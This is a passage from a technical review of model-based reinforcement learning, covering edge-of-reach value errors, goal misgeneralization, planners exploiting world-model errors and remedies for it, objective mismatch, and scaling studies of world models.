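A value function can fail in this way even when the dynamics model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Like MBPO, these agents train on short rollouts from states in that dataset.

Suppose the recordings cover cells 1 to 5 of a corridor, the agent moves one cell at a time, and each rollout lasts three steps. A rollout from cell 5 can pass through cells 6 and 7, so the agent can practise moving on from both, but it can reach cell 8 only on the last step. The value of cell 8 then helps set the value of cell 7, but no update ever corrects the value of cell 8. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. If the network overestimates the value of cell 8, the policy learns to head there. Raising the value of cell 7 may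 also raise that of cell 8, because the network generalizes between them, and the values can then grow without limit.

Sims and colleagues separated this problem from model error by replacing the learned dynamics with the true simulator and changing nothing else. They used MOBILE, one of several methods that penalize uncertain predictions. The table gives average scores over three sets of recordings for each simulated robot, on a scale where about 100 is expert performance. RAVL is their own method.

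| Robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Two-legged walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With perfect dynamics, MOBILE's performance collapsed on the walker and on most of the hopper's recordings, but dropped little on the cheetah. The true simulator has no uncertainty, so its uncertainty penalty vanished. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalty had been helping for an unintended reason. Predictions tend to be uncertain far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so the penalty had discouraged the agent from going there.

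They checked whether the agent might instead have found false rewards in a learned model. The values it learned would have required predicted rewards of around 100 million, but the rewards in its rollouts stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

A smaller experiment isolated the cause. An agent moved on a plane with known dynamics and trained on 10-step rollouts, although real episodes lasted 30 steps. Its value estimates grew without limit, and it ended up heading for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

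No real agent has those correct values, so RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The value functions' estimates differ most for states whose values were never updated, so the minimum estimate is low there. RAVL worked about equally well with learned and true dynamics. It also did well on image-based tasks, where it used DreamerV2, so the remedy is not limited to models that predict physical states.

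Longer rollouts also help because they leave fewer states that the agent can reach only at the end of a rollout. *Long-horizon Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism* reports that they are critical for reducing overestimated values once the agent no longer avoids uncertain predictions. This qualifies the earlier argument for short rollouts, which limit compounding error but leave the value function to estimate more of the return. An agent in an unfamiliar place may face the same trade-off, although the robots here were tested on familiar tasks. Hamrick and colleagues' mazes are closer to the unfamiliar case, because search fell short there even with the real simulator.

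### Reward predictors that learn the wrong thing

Errors in a reward predictor can come from outdated data, as with T1, or from a pattern that held only in training. In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent may learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. Both behaviors earn the same reward unless the coin is moved. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses this example and calls a learned reward's dependence on such a coincidence "reward confusion".

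*CoinRun* (2023) defines the resulting behaviour, goal misgeneralization, in terms of two rewards. In training, the agent's policy maximizes both the intended reward R and some other reward R′. In a changed environment, it still acts capably and earns R′, but earns little of R. An agent that acts incompetently, for example by bumping into walls, does not meet this definition.

A model-based agent could fail in this way even if its dynamics model were perfect. The dynamics model could predict that running right leads past the coin to the end wall, while the reward predictor gives 10 points for the wall and none for the coin. With that reward predictor, better planning would only make the agent reach the wall more reliably.

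There is little evidence that model-based agents learn a wrong reward from correct examples. The standard CoinRun result comes from a model-free agent, which has no separate reward predictor to inspect. Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on unseen Procgen levels, but the coin stays on the right in those levels, so a good CoinRun score doesn't show which goal the agent learned. The closest case so far is LEXA, whose achiever learned to match the robot arm's position in the goal image and ignored the objects in the kitchen. But LEXA's designers had chosen the measure of similarity that led to this behavior, so the agent had not learned a wrong reward from correct examples.

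There is more evidence about reward models outside this field. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that models trained on human judgments can generalize badly even when every label is correct. Because those models usually score text or behaviour as a whole, the finding shows only that the same failure is plausible in Dreamer or MuZero, not how common it is.

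A simple, direct test would be to train Dreamer on ordinary CoinRun levels, move the coin, and compare the rewards it predicts at the coin and at the end wall. If it predicted more reward at the wall, researchers could replace the reward predictor with the true reward and retrain the actor and critic in the same world model. If the agent then went to the coin, its dynamics predictions would have been sound and its reward predictions wrong.

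## Planners that exploit errors in their model

A dynamics model can mislead a planner even if the model's errors are random and average to zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, which may be a good plan or one whose return the model overestimates. Model exploitation occurs when a planner or policy chooses actions that score well only because of the model's errors.

### Why the best-looking plan tends to be overrated

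Suppose that every plan a planner considers would really earn 10 points. The model's score for each plan has an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the planner keeps only the highest:

| Number of plans | Expected score of the chosen plan | Real return | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 0.0 |
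| 10 | 11.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 13.9 | 10 | 3.9 |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi et al., 2026) notes that the overestimate grows roughly as σ√(2 ln L), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and L is the number of nearly tied plans.

The overestimate does no harm here because all the plans are equally good. It can do harm if the planner also has a plan worth 12 points that the model scores exactly, perhaps because that plan stays in familiar situations. With 10 uncertain plans, the planner wrongly prefers one of them about 21 percent of the time. With 100 it does so 90 percent of the time, and with 1,000 almost always. Searching more widely therefore makes the decision worse. Halving the errors would reduce the rate of wrong choices to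 about 3 percent, even with 1,000 uncertain plans.

In practice, a model's errors are not independent, since similar plans share them. But the cross-entropy method keeps sampling near its best plans, so its later rounds contain many near-ties. Lu and colleagues ran each of the final candidates from such searches in the simulator. As they added candidates, the plan with the best outcome in the simulator kept getting better, while the plan the model ranked highest soon stopped improving.

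*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy earns more than another in the model but less in the environment. It proves that such a pair exists whenever the model and the environment rank policies differently at all. The result requires that the policies considered include all small variations of at least one policy, and that they don't all earn the same in the model. It holds even if all the policies considered are close to optimal.

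The result is weaker than it sounds, because it counts reversals of any size, including ones a planner may never find. The paper also limits how large a reversal can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a one-step total-variation error of at most 0.001, one policy cannot beat another by more than about 9 points in the model and also lose to it by more than about 9 points in the environment, out of a maximum return of 100. A simpler, looser limit is δ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the one-step error. This limit quadruples when the effective horizon doubles.

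### The agent that stopped fireballs from forming

A well-known early example is the Doom agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained entirely inside its model. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent's score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100. The model learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die.

In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that sometimes kept the model's monsters from shooting at all. It could also move in ways that made a fireball vanish as it formed, which is impossible in the real game. The controller received the model's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber suggest helped it find these movements.

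The model draws each next frame at random from several possibilities, and a temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
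| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored close to the maximum in the model but slightly below the random-play score of 210 in the game. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the game than in the model and beat the best score on the public leaderboard (820).

The low scores had another cause besides exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so every policy looked nearly perfect and the agent had no fireballs to practise dodging. Extra randomness makes errors harder to exploit, but too much makes it too difficult for the agent to learn in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing agents in the real game, where scores varied widely between episodes.

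### Averaging over several models

A plan that exploits an error in one network may score badly in another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which trains five networks on different random resamplings of the same data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents randomness in the environment, while differences between the networks represent a lack of data.

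PETS scores a plan by making many copies of the current state and advancing each copy with one of the networks. The cross-entropy method then searches for the plan with the highest average reward. If one network predicts 20 points for a plan and the other four predict 5, the average is 8, so a plan that all five score at 10 would rank higher.

PETS matched the final performance of model-free methods on several simulated control tasks. On the cheetah task, it needed 8 times less data than soft actor-critic and 125 times less than PPO. Both comparisons measure sample efficiency on the training task.

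Using five networks takes more computation than using one, both in training and in scoring each plan. The planner can also still exploit errors despite the averaging. If the one optimistic network predicted 40 points instead of 20, the average would be 12 and the planner would choose the bad plan. Chua and colleagues also warn that a network's predicted variance can take any value on inputs unlike its training data.

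### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

An agent that keeps collecting data can try an overrated plan, see it fail and correct its model. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore reduced the reward wherever the model might be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's total-variation error for that state and action, and λ scales the penalty. If λ = γR_max/(1 − γ), the reasoning behind the simulation lemma shows that an error of u can change the expected future reward by at most λu. Subtracting λu at every step therefore gives a predicted return that is never higher than the real one. An agent that maximizes this lower bound is guaranteed to do almost as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

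At γ = 0.99, the theoretical value of λ is 99 R_max, so an error bound of just 0.01 produces a penalty of nearly the maximum reward for a step. The true error is also unknown, so in practice Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any network in their ensemble predicted, which is not guaranteed to bound the error. They also tuned λ instead of using its theoretical value.

Two experiments tested MOPO on new tasks using fixed sets of recordings. In the first, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah learning to run, and the new task was to jump while running. In the second, they showed a four-legged robot learning to run forward, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. Every method received the recordings with rewards recalculated for the new task. SAC is soft actor-critic, and BRAC-p and BRAC-v are model-free methods that discourage departures from the recorded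 behaviour.

| Method | Cheetah, jumping | Four-legged robot, at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Best recorded episode | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| SAC, model-free | −3,588 | −966 |
| BRAC-p, model-free | 1,070 | 1,807 |
| BRAC-v, model-free | 871 | 2,333 |
| MBPO, model without penalty | 2,971 | 14 |
| MOPO, model with penalty | 4,017 | 2,531 |

This is fairly direct evidence that a model can help when the reward changes. On the jumping task, both model-based agents clearly beat the best recorded episode, and no model-free agent did. On the other task, the model was useless without the penalty, and MOPO's lead over BRAC-v was small.

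The penalty can also lower performance. On recordings of a one-legged hopping robot that included expert behaviour, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for imitating the recordings.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a cutoff. It trains four dynamics networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the model sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and keeps receiving a low reward.

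MOReL averaged 64.4 on 12 standard sets of recordings, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for CQL, a model-free method. Without the cutoff, the policy's real performance on three of four robots often dropped after a few hundred updates in the model. With the cutoff, the return in the pessimistic model never rose far above the real return, which is consistent with the cutoff preventing exploitation. However, Sims and colleagues found that a similar penalty worked partly by keeping the agent away from states whose values it had never learned. Scores like these may therefore overstate how well such methods catch errors in the dynamics.

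MOReL's performance depends on the recorded data it learns from. On the hopping robot, its return was 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy but 2,354 with data from an untrained one. The cutoff also blocks any route through unknown states, even a short one, while MOPO's penalty allows a few risky steps if the reward beyond them is large enough.

Pessimism keeps an agent from pursuing rewards that its model wrongly predicts, but it can also keep the agent from finding real rewards when it has to generalize. On the five-by-five board, recordings of the loop through A contain only five of the 100 cell-action pairs. If the networks disagree about the other 95, a MOReL agent has no reason to leave the loop when A stops yielding a reward.

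### Staying near the data

Other methods limit how far the agent can move from familiar situations. MBPO does this with short rollouts and MuZero with its policy prior. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that regularize the value function on state-action pairs missing from the recordings. All of these methods carry the same risk as MOReL's cutoff when the task changes.

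### Whether disagreement reveals the errors that planners find

MOReL's results suggest that disagreement between networks reveals enough errors to be useful. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If five networks trained on the A loop all predict a step north whatever the action, they don't disagree, even though they are wrong about every action that doesn't move the agent north.

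Lu and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of such networks are correlated. They trained the published versions of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM further, with three random seeds for each training method, and compared the resulting checkpoints' errors on the best tenth of each set of plans. The independent share, which is one minus the correlation between two checkpoints' errors, was between 0 and 28 percent. These checkpoints shared a starting point, so networks trained separately from scratch might have fewer errors in common. Using a different training method for each checkpoint raised the independent share for every combination of model and task.

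They then combined three checkpoints in a rule called Decision-Aligned Selection. It rescales each checkpoint's predicted costs to the same mean and spread, and chooses the plan with the lowest value of

average cost + β × disagreement

where disagreement is the standard deviation of the three costs. On fixed sets of plans, averaging alone (β = 0) chose better than a single checkpoint in 16 of 18 configurations. Adding the penalty reduced this to 12 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 2. But when the agent replanned as it went on the block-pushing task Push-T, the penalty raised success from 90.8 to 92.0 percent.

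A single checkpoint succeeded 89.6 percent of the time on the same task, and 89.3 percent when it could compare three times as many plans, so combining checkpoints helped more than a larger search. But the average benefit was only 0.5 percentage points across the nine LeWorldModel comparisons that Lu and colleagues specified in advance, including Push-T. Planning also took about three times as long.

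The evidence that disagreement identifies the errors planners exploit is therefore mixed. Other label-free error signals may also track errors well on recorded behaviour but miss them in the plans that a search favours.

### Planning by gradient

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied a planner that is especially prone to exploiting errors in its model. Because the model is a differentiable neural network, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the predicted distance to the goal. It starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce that distance. This needs far fewer predictions than sampling, but it may lead the planner into narrow errors that random samples would miss.

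Agrawal and colleagues measured exploitation of model errors as a plan's real distance from the goal minus its predicted distance, both in the latent space of the world model DINO-WM. On 50 unseen trajectories in a maze, the gradient-based planner steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the real one, so the gap grew. Plans from the cross-entropy method had almost no gap.

They tried two ways of retraining the model. The first ran the planner's own action sequences in the simulator and added the real outcomes to the training data. The second was adversarial training, which needs no simulator. It shifts the latent state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

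minimize E[ max ‖f(zₜ + δ_z, aₜ + δ_a) − zₜ₊₁‖² ]

Here f is the dynamics model, and the maximum is over shifts δ_z and δ_a up to a fixed size. The table shows success rates in percent:

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, retrained on its own plans | Gradient, adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
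| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Retraining the model on the planner's own action sequences gave it data where the planner had gone wrong, but this improved success only in the maze and did not reduce the gap. This result counts against the view that poor coverage explains most model errors. Adversarial training reduced the gap. It made the predicted distance vary more smoothly with the actions, which removed many false minima. The planner then matched or beat the cross-entropy method on these tasks in about a tenth of the time.

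Retraining on the planner's own action sequences requires a simulator, which real tasks often lack. Adversarial training requires choosing the size of the shifts, and large ones can hurt performance. This is possibly because the target stays the same when the action changes, so large shifts could teach the model to ignore actions.

### When lower prediction error does not give better plans

A dynamics model is usually trained to predict recorded transitions, while a planner uses it to find actions that earn high reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this difference in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and showed that better prediction need not bring higher reward. They trained 1,000 models for Cart Pole and 2,400 for the cheetah, and compared the likelihood each assigned to a set of transitions with the reward a planner earned using it. Models that assigned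 higher likelihood to expert data tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data from the whole state space had no clear relationship with reward.

Lambert and colleagues also took a Cart Pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that models with similar likelihoods can earn very different rewards, but because the low-reward model was found by a deliberate search, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

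One remedy is to give more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance and specializes the model to one task. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that such specialization is often acceptable for a single task but is a serious problem when the environment changes.

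A planner can choose better with a less accurate model. Suppose a cart's goal is at position 2, and two plans would actually move it to 1.0 and 1.4. One model predicts 0.5 and 0.9, with a mean squared error of 0.25, but a planner using it correctly chooses the second plan. Another model predicts 1.3 and 1.1, with an error of only 0.09, but a planner using it chooses the first plan.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of trained models into a part that all plans from the same state share and a part that differs between plans. They tested four kinds of model, including PLDM, DINO-WM and DreamerV3, on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 plans per state. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed between plans led to better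 choices than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error.

A shared error can be harmful because it has the same effect as moving the goal. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part of the error worked better on two tasks. Min and colleagues also tried to improve planning by changing the training loss. In 72 training runs, some changes improved the predicted differences between plans but did not clearly raise planning success.

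Prediction error can fall because the latent state has become useless. When Min and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps LeWorldModel's encoder from collapsing, prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude and planning success dropped on every task.

Lu and colleagues tested which improvements in prediction lead to better choices. They took six published models, each trained for one task, and continued training each one with three methods, which gave 18 configurations. For each state, they ran a fixed set of 128 plans in the simulator, then compared the models on those plans. Their measure, the decision-relevant residual, is the error that remains in the predicted costs after the best possible shift and rescaling. Neither adjustment changes which plan has the lowest cost.

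Prediction error fell in all 18 configurations, but improvement in the chosen plans correlated more strongly with the reduction in the residual (0.82) than with the reduction in prediction error (0.61). For example, further training lowered prediction error by 23 percent both for DINO-WM on Push-T and for LeWorldModel on a cube-moving task, but the residual fell by 19 percent on Push-T and only 3 percent on the cube task. The training closed 57 percent of the gap between the model's choices and choices based on the real outcomes on Push-T, but only 8 percent on the cube task.

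Measuring this residual requires a simulator to run the plans. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test, the Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix, that needs only recorded transitions. The test trains one small network to recover the action from two successive real latent states, and another to recover it from a real latent state and the model's prediction of the next one. Testing each network on both kinds of transition gives four error values.

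On the cube-moving task, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how well the first network recovered actions from real transitions, and 0.50 with prediction loss. Chen and colleagues then trained versions of LeWorldModel with an extra loss that made actions easier to recover from real transitions. Success rose from 74 to 84 percent on the cube task, from 87 to 92 percent in a two-room environment and from 96 to 100 percent on Push-T.

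When actions were instead made easier to recover from predicted transitions, success on the cube task rose to only 78 percent. The model had learned to encode the action in its predictions in a way that real transitions did not. An agent that checks only whether its predictions match its actions could therefore miss this failure.

A score based on these measurements correctly ranked 83 percent of model pairs on the cube task by planning success, and 99 percent of those whose success rates differed by more than 5 percentage points. Computing the score took a few seconds per model, compared with minutes to hours for planning tests in a simulator. However, Chen and colleagues fitted the score's one adjustable weight on the same task. When they used a weight fitted on LeWorldModel variants to compare those models with DINO-WM, accuracy was 69 percent, and refitting the weight raised it to 90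 percent.

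## Scaling studies and tests across domains

Most of the models in the experiments described so far were small and learned from one environment. Researchers have since trained much larger ones on years of gameplay or on recordings from many kinds of robot. More data and parameters usually improve predictions on familiar data, but it is much less clear that they improve predictions in situations missing from the training data.

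### Scaling laws for world models and policies

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls as researchers add parameters, data or computation. A common form is

L(C) = E + A C⁻ᶜ

where L is the error, C is the amount of computation in training, and E is a floor that extra computation doesn't remove. A and the exponent c come from the fit. If c is 0.15, ten times as much computation removes about 29 percent of the error above the floor.

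Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, fitted scaling laws for world models and policies trained on 8.6 years of recorded human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a multiplayer combat game with seven maps. The world models predicted the next image from earlier images and actions. The policies predicted the player's next action, a form of imitation called behaviour cloning. A separate network, the tokenizer, first turned each image into 256 or 540 discrete codes, except in one version of the policy, which received each image as a single vector.

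A fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of data. Pearce and colleagues found that the best model size and the best amount of data both grow as powers of the amount of computation, C. The table uses their exponents to show how much each grows when computation increases tenfold.

| Model | Input per image | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
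| World model | 256 codes | × 3.1 | × 3.2 |
| World model | 540 codes | × 4.2 | × 2.3 |
| Policy | 540 codes | × 2.1 | × 4.8 |
| Policy | One vector | × 4.6 | × 2.2 |

The first row closely matches the balance researchers had found for language models. With 540 codes per image, the tokenizer compresses less and the balance shifts toward larger models. Pearce and colleagues saw the same shift when they varied the number of codes on a set of robot recordings. The exponents also depend on the fitting method. A second method gave growth of 3.0 instead of 4.6 for the last policy's parameters.

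Among models trained with 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the best world model had 110 million parameters, while the best policy with the same input had 11 million. This is partly because a world model gets feedback on 97 percent of the codes in its input sequence and a policy on only 3 percent. The world model's feedback is also more specific, since a code for an image patch describes a particular colour and texture, while a player may go straight ahead for many reasons. The result doesn't settle whether dynamics are harder to learn than behaviour. Much of the world model's extra capacity may go into details that don't affect decisions, such as the waves around an anchored boat.

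The scaling law for the world model with 256 codes correctly predicted the loss, size and data of an 894-million-parameter model trained with ten times more computation than any model in the fit. But the loss was measured on the same game and maps as the training data, and Pearce and colleagues did not test transfer to another map or game. They found a correlation of about 0.8 between the loss and the quality of generated video, but left open how well the loss predicts performance on later tasks.

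### Prediction and planning in new scenes

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, came closer to measuring generalization. They trained dynamics models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, with the same frozen image encoder throughout. They then measured the error of nine-step rollouts in scenes absent from training. The error followed a law in which the exponent itself changes with computation:

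L(C) = E + A C^(α − γ ln C)

A fit to the errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two largest models, which were roughly 0.2, to within about 0.001. The fit also put the largest models close to the lowest error possible with the same recipe and data, so more computation alone would bring little improvement. The test scenes were new, but the models had already been trained on the same robots, because the training set included other recordings from both sources of test data.

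The models also planned toward goal images in simulated kitchens. They began to succeed at moving the gripper to a target pose at about 10²⁰ training operations, and at doing so while holding an object at about 3 × 10²⁰. Reaching around an obstacle took about 10²¹. No model succeeded at pushing an object until about 10²², even though Zholus and colleagues counted any movement toward the target as a success.

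Zholus and colleagues first trained the models on rollouts of only two steps. Larger models did not plan around the obstacle more reliably, and a 300-million-parameter model beat one with a billion. When they used ten-step rollouts and sharper images in the last phase of training, performance rose steadily with computation. The fitted floor, E, also fell, so it depends on the training recipe and is not a fixed limit on what a model can learn. They compared RoboJEPA only with robot policies that were trained differently and took text instructions, so the results don't show whether a policy would have improved as quickly on the same data.

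### Simple physics inside and outside the training range

An average error over new scenes can hide large differences between kinds of novelty. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested these kinds separately, using simulated videos of balls that move at constant speed, collide or fall in an arc. They trained video models of 22 to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and generated the rest. The models took no actions as input, so the experiment tests only the predictive side of a world model.

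For a ball moving at constant speed, going from the smallest model and dataset to the largest cut the velocity error within the training range from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the measurement error of 0.010. For sizes and speeds outside that range, the largest of these models had an error of 0.427. A medium-sized model's out-of-range error did not fall steadily with more data. It went from 0.433 to 0.328 and then to 0.358 as the dataset grew a hundredfold in two steps. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

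The rule that the ball keeps its speed is very simple, but the models did not learn a version of it that held outside the training range.

The results were different for new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes in which a red ball and four of eight types of object fall and collide, so there are 70 possible combinations. They held ten out of training and asked people whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics. The table shows the percentage judged to break them.

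| Parameters | Combinations in training | Videos | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3 | 67 |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3 | 18 |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2 | 10 |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3 | 24 |

Both variety and model size helped. The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the table alone can't separate the effect of variety from that of more data. But in another test, Kang and colleagues kept the number of videos at 200,000 and left out a range of speeds. Models trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to make a medium-speed ball drift toward one of those speeds. Including some medium speeds improved predictions for the rest of the gap without adding more data. The models also predicted collisions well for missing pairs of speeds, as long as the training data surrounded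 those pairs.

### Copying the nearest example

Kang and colleagues then examined how the models fail. They trained one model on videos of fast balls moving right, and another on the same videos plus mirror images of balls moving left. Given a slow ball moving right, the first model tended to speed it up, while the second sometimes made it turn left. A slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to the left-moving balls than a fast ball moving right is, so the second model may have treated the mirrored videos as the nearest match.

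They also trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, the model turned the balls into squares and the squares into balls right after the given frames. Similar tests on other pairs of attributes showed that the models matched examples by colour first, then size, velocity and shape.

This is strong evidence that these models imitate similar cases when they leave their training range. But each model learned from scratch on one kind of synthetic video, which limits how widely the result applies. A model trained on much more varied video might fail in the same way but encounter fewer situations outside its range. Kang and colleagues similarly recommend more varied combinations in the training data, because a larger model helps most when the data is diverse.

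Later work has qualified this finding but not overturned it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) ran three large video generators backward, from real videos to noise, and trained linear probes on their internal activations. Probes on the best generator distinguished physically plausible videos from impossible ones 81 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained on prediction. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input performed at chance. On Kang and colleagues' videos of falling balls, the probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly and the starting velocity nearly as well.

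A generator can therefore carry physical information that its videos don't reflect. But the videos in the velocity test already showed the ball moving, so the generators only had to preserve what was visible. Being able to read off a velocity also doesn't show that a generator would apply the right law at a velocity absent from training, which Esmati and colleagues did not test. Generated videos still contain basic errors. *Principia* (2026) includes a generated scene of two falling balls in which a third appears, and a pendulum scene in which the bobs swing to the centre and hover.

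### One recipe in many domains

When researchers call an agent "general", they often mean that its algorithm works in many domains without adjustment. For example, the third version of Dreamer uses the same hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training) for Atari games, robot control and Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues ran it in Minecraft with its default settings, and every agent found diamonds within 100 million steps. Several strong baselines got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

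This is good evidence that the recipe is robust. But *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) points out that Dreamer trains a separate model for each environment, so the Minecraft agent gained nothing from what another agent had learned in Atari. Even within Minecraft, the agent kept encountering new worlds throughout training, because each episode takes place in a newly generated one.

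Other methods are less robust. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found that MBPO does well on the simulated robots of the Gym benchmark but poorly on those of DeepMind Control, even though the two benchmarks have similar robots and use the same physics simulator. A lead over model-free methods on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another, which calls for caution about MBPO's gains in sample efficiency on Ant and Hopper. The result doesn't show that a trained MBPO model fails to transfer, because the agent learns each task from scratch.

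### One network for many tasks

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) used one set of hyperparameters to train separate TD-MPC2 agents on 104 simulated control tasks, where the method compared well with model-free and model-based alternatives. They also trained agents of 1 million to 317 million parameters, each on 80 tasks with different bodies and action spaces. Performance increased with model and data size.

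TD-MPC2 plans in a latent space and doesn't reconstruct images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form of the losses for this family of agents:

(r̂ₜ − rₜ)² + (Q̂(zₜ, aₜ) − yₜ)² + ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − sg(zₜ₊₁)‖²

The terms train the reward predictor, the value function (with target y) and the dynamics model. The first two depend on the rewards of the training tasks. In the 80-task result, the agent performs the tasks it trained on, so the result measures how much one network can learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists transfer between tasks as an open problem.

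Model-free agents can also share one network across tasks. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) argues that large value functions are efficient multi-task learners and tests them on the same 80 tasks. Varied data also helps policies that learn by imitation. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a large robotics study in which zero-shot performance improved with more varied environments and objects, nearly following a power law. So when a world model improves with more varied data, the improvement may come from the data rather than from learning a model.

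In 2026 Hansen, Su and Wang extended this approach to 200 tasks in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*. The tasks come from ten domains, including robot manipulation, walking, navigation and arcade games. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same tasks to test another multi-task method. Hansen and Wang's study of hallucination also used them for training, and its ten additional tasks test transfer, which the original 200 do not.

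*PWM* (2024) reuses a multi-task world model in another way. It uses a trained dynamics model and reward predictor to calculate the gradient of the predicted return with respect to the policy's parameters, then updates the policy along that gradient. The policy needs no search at decision time. The method assumes that the reward predictor already covers the task. It may also tend to exploit model errors, as Agrawal and colleagues' gradient-based planner did.

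Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learns to play Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without acting in the game. In the test, the agent starts with an empty inventory in a randomly generated world and has 60 minutes to work through a sequence of subtasks that leads to a diamond. The paper compares it with other agents that learn only from recordings. The test covers new layouts, but the rules are familiar and so are the goals, because the rewards for all 20 subtasks come from events in the recordings of human play.

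### When sharing a model helps and when it hurts

Kim tested how model size and shared training interact. He recorded 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games and trained transformer world models of about 6 to 300 million parameters on each game separately. On held-out data, larger models had lower error in 12 games and higher error in six, including Breakout and Ms. Pacman. In six other games, increasing the size soon stopped affecting the error, and in the last two, the error rose with size before falling.

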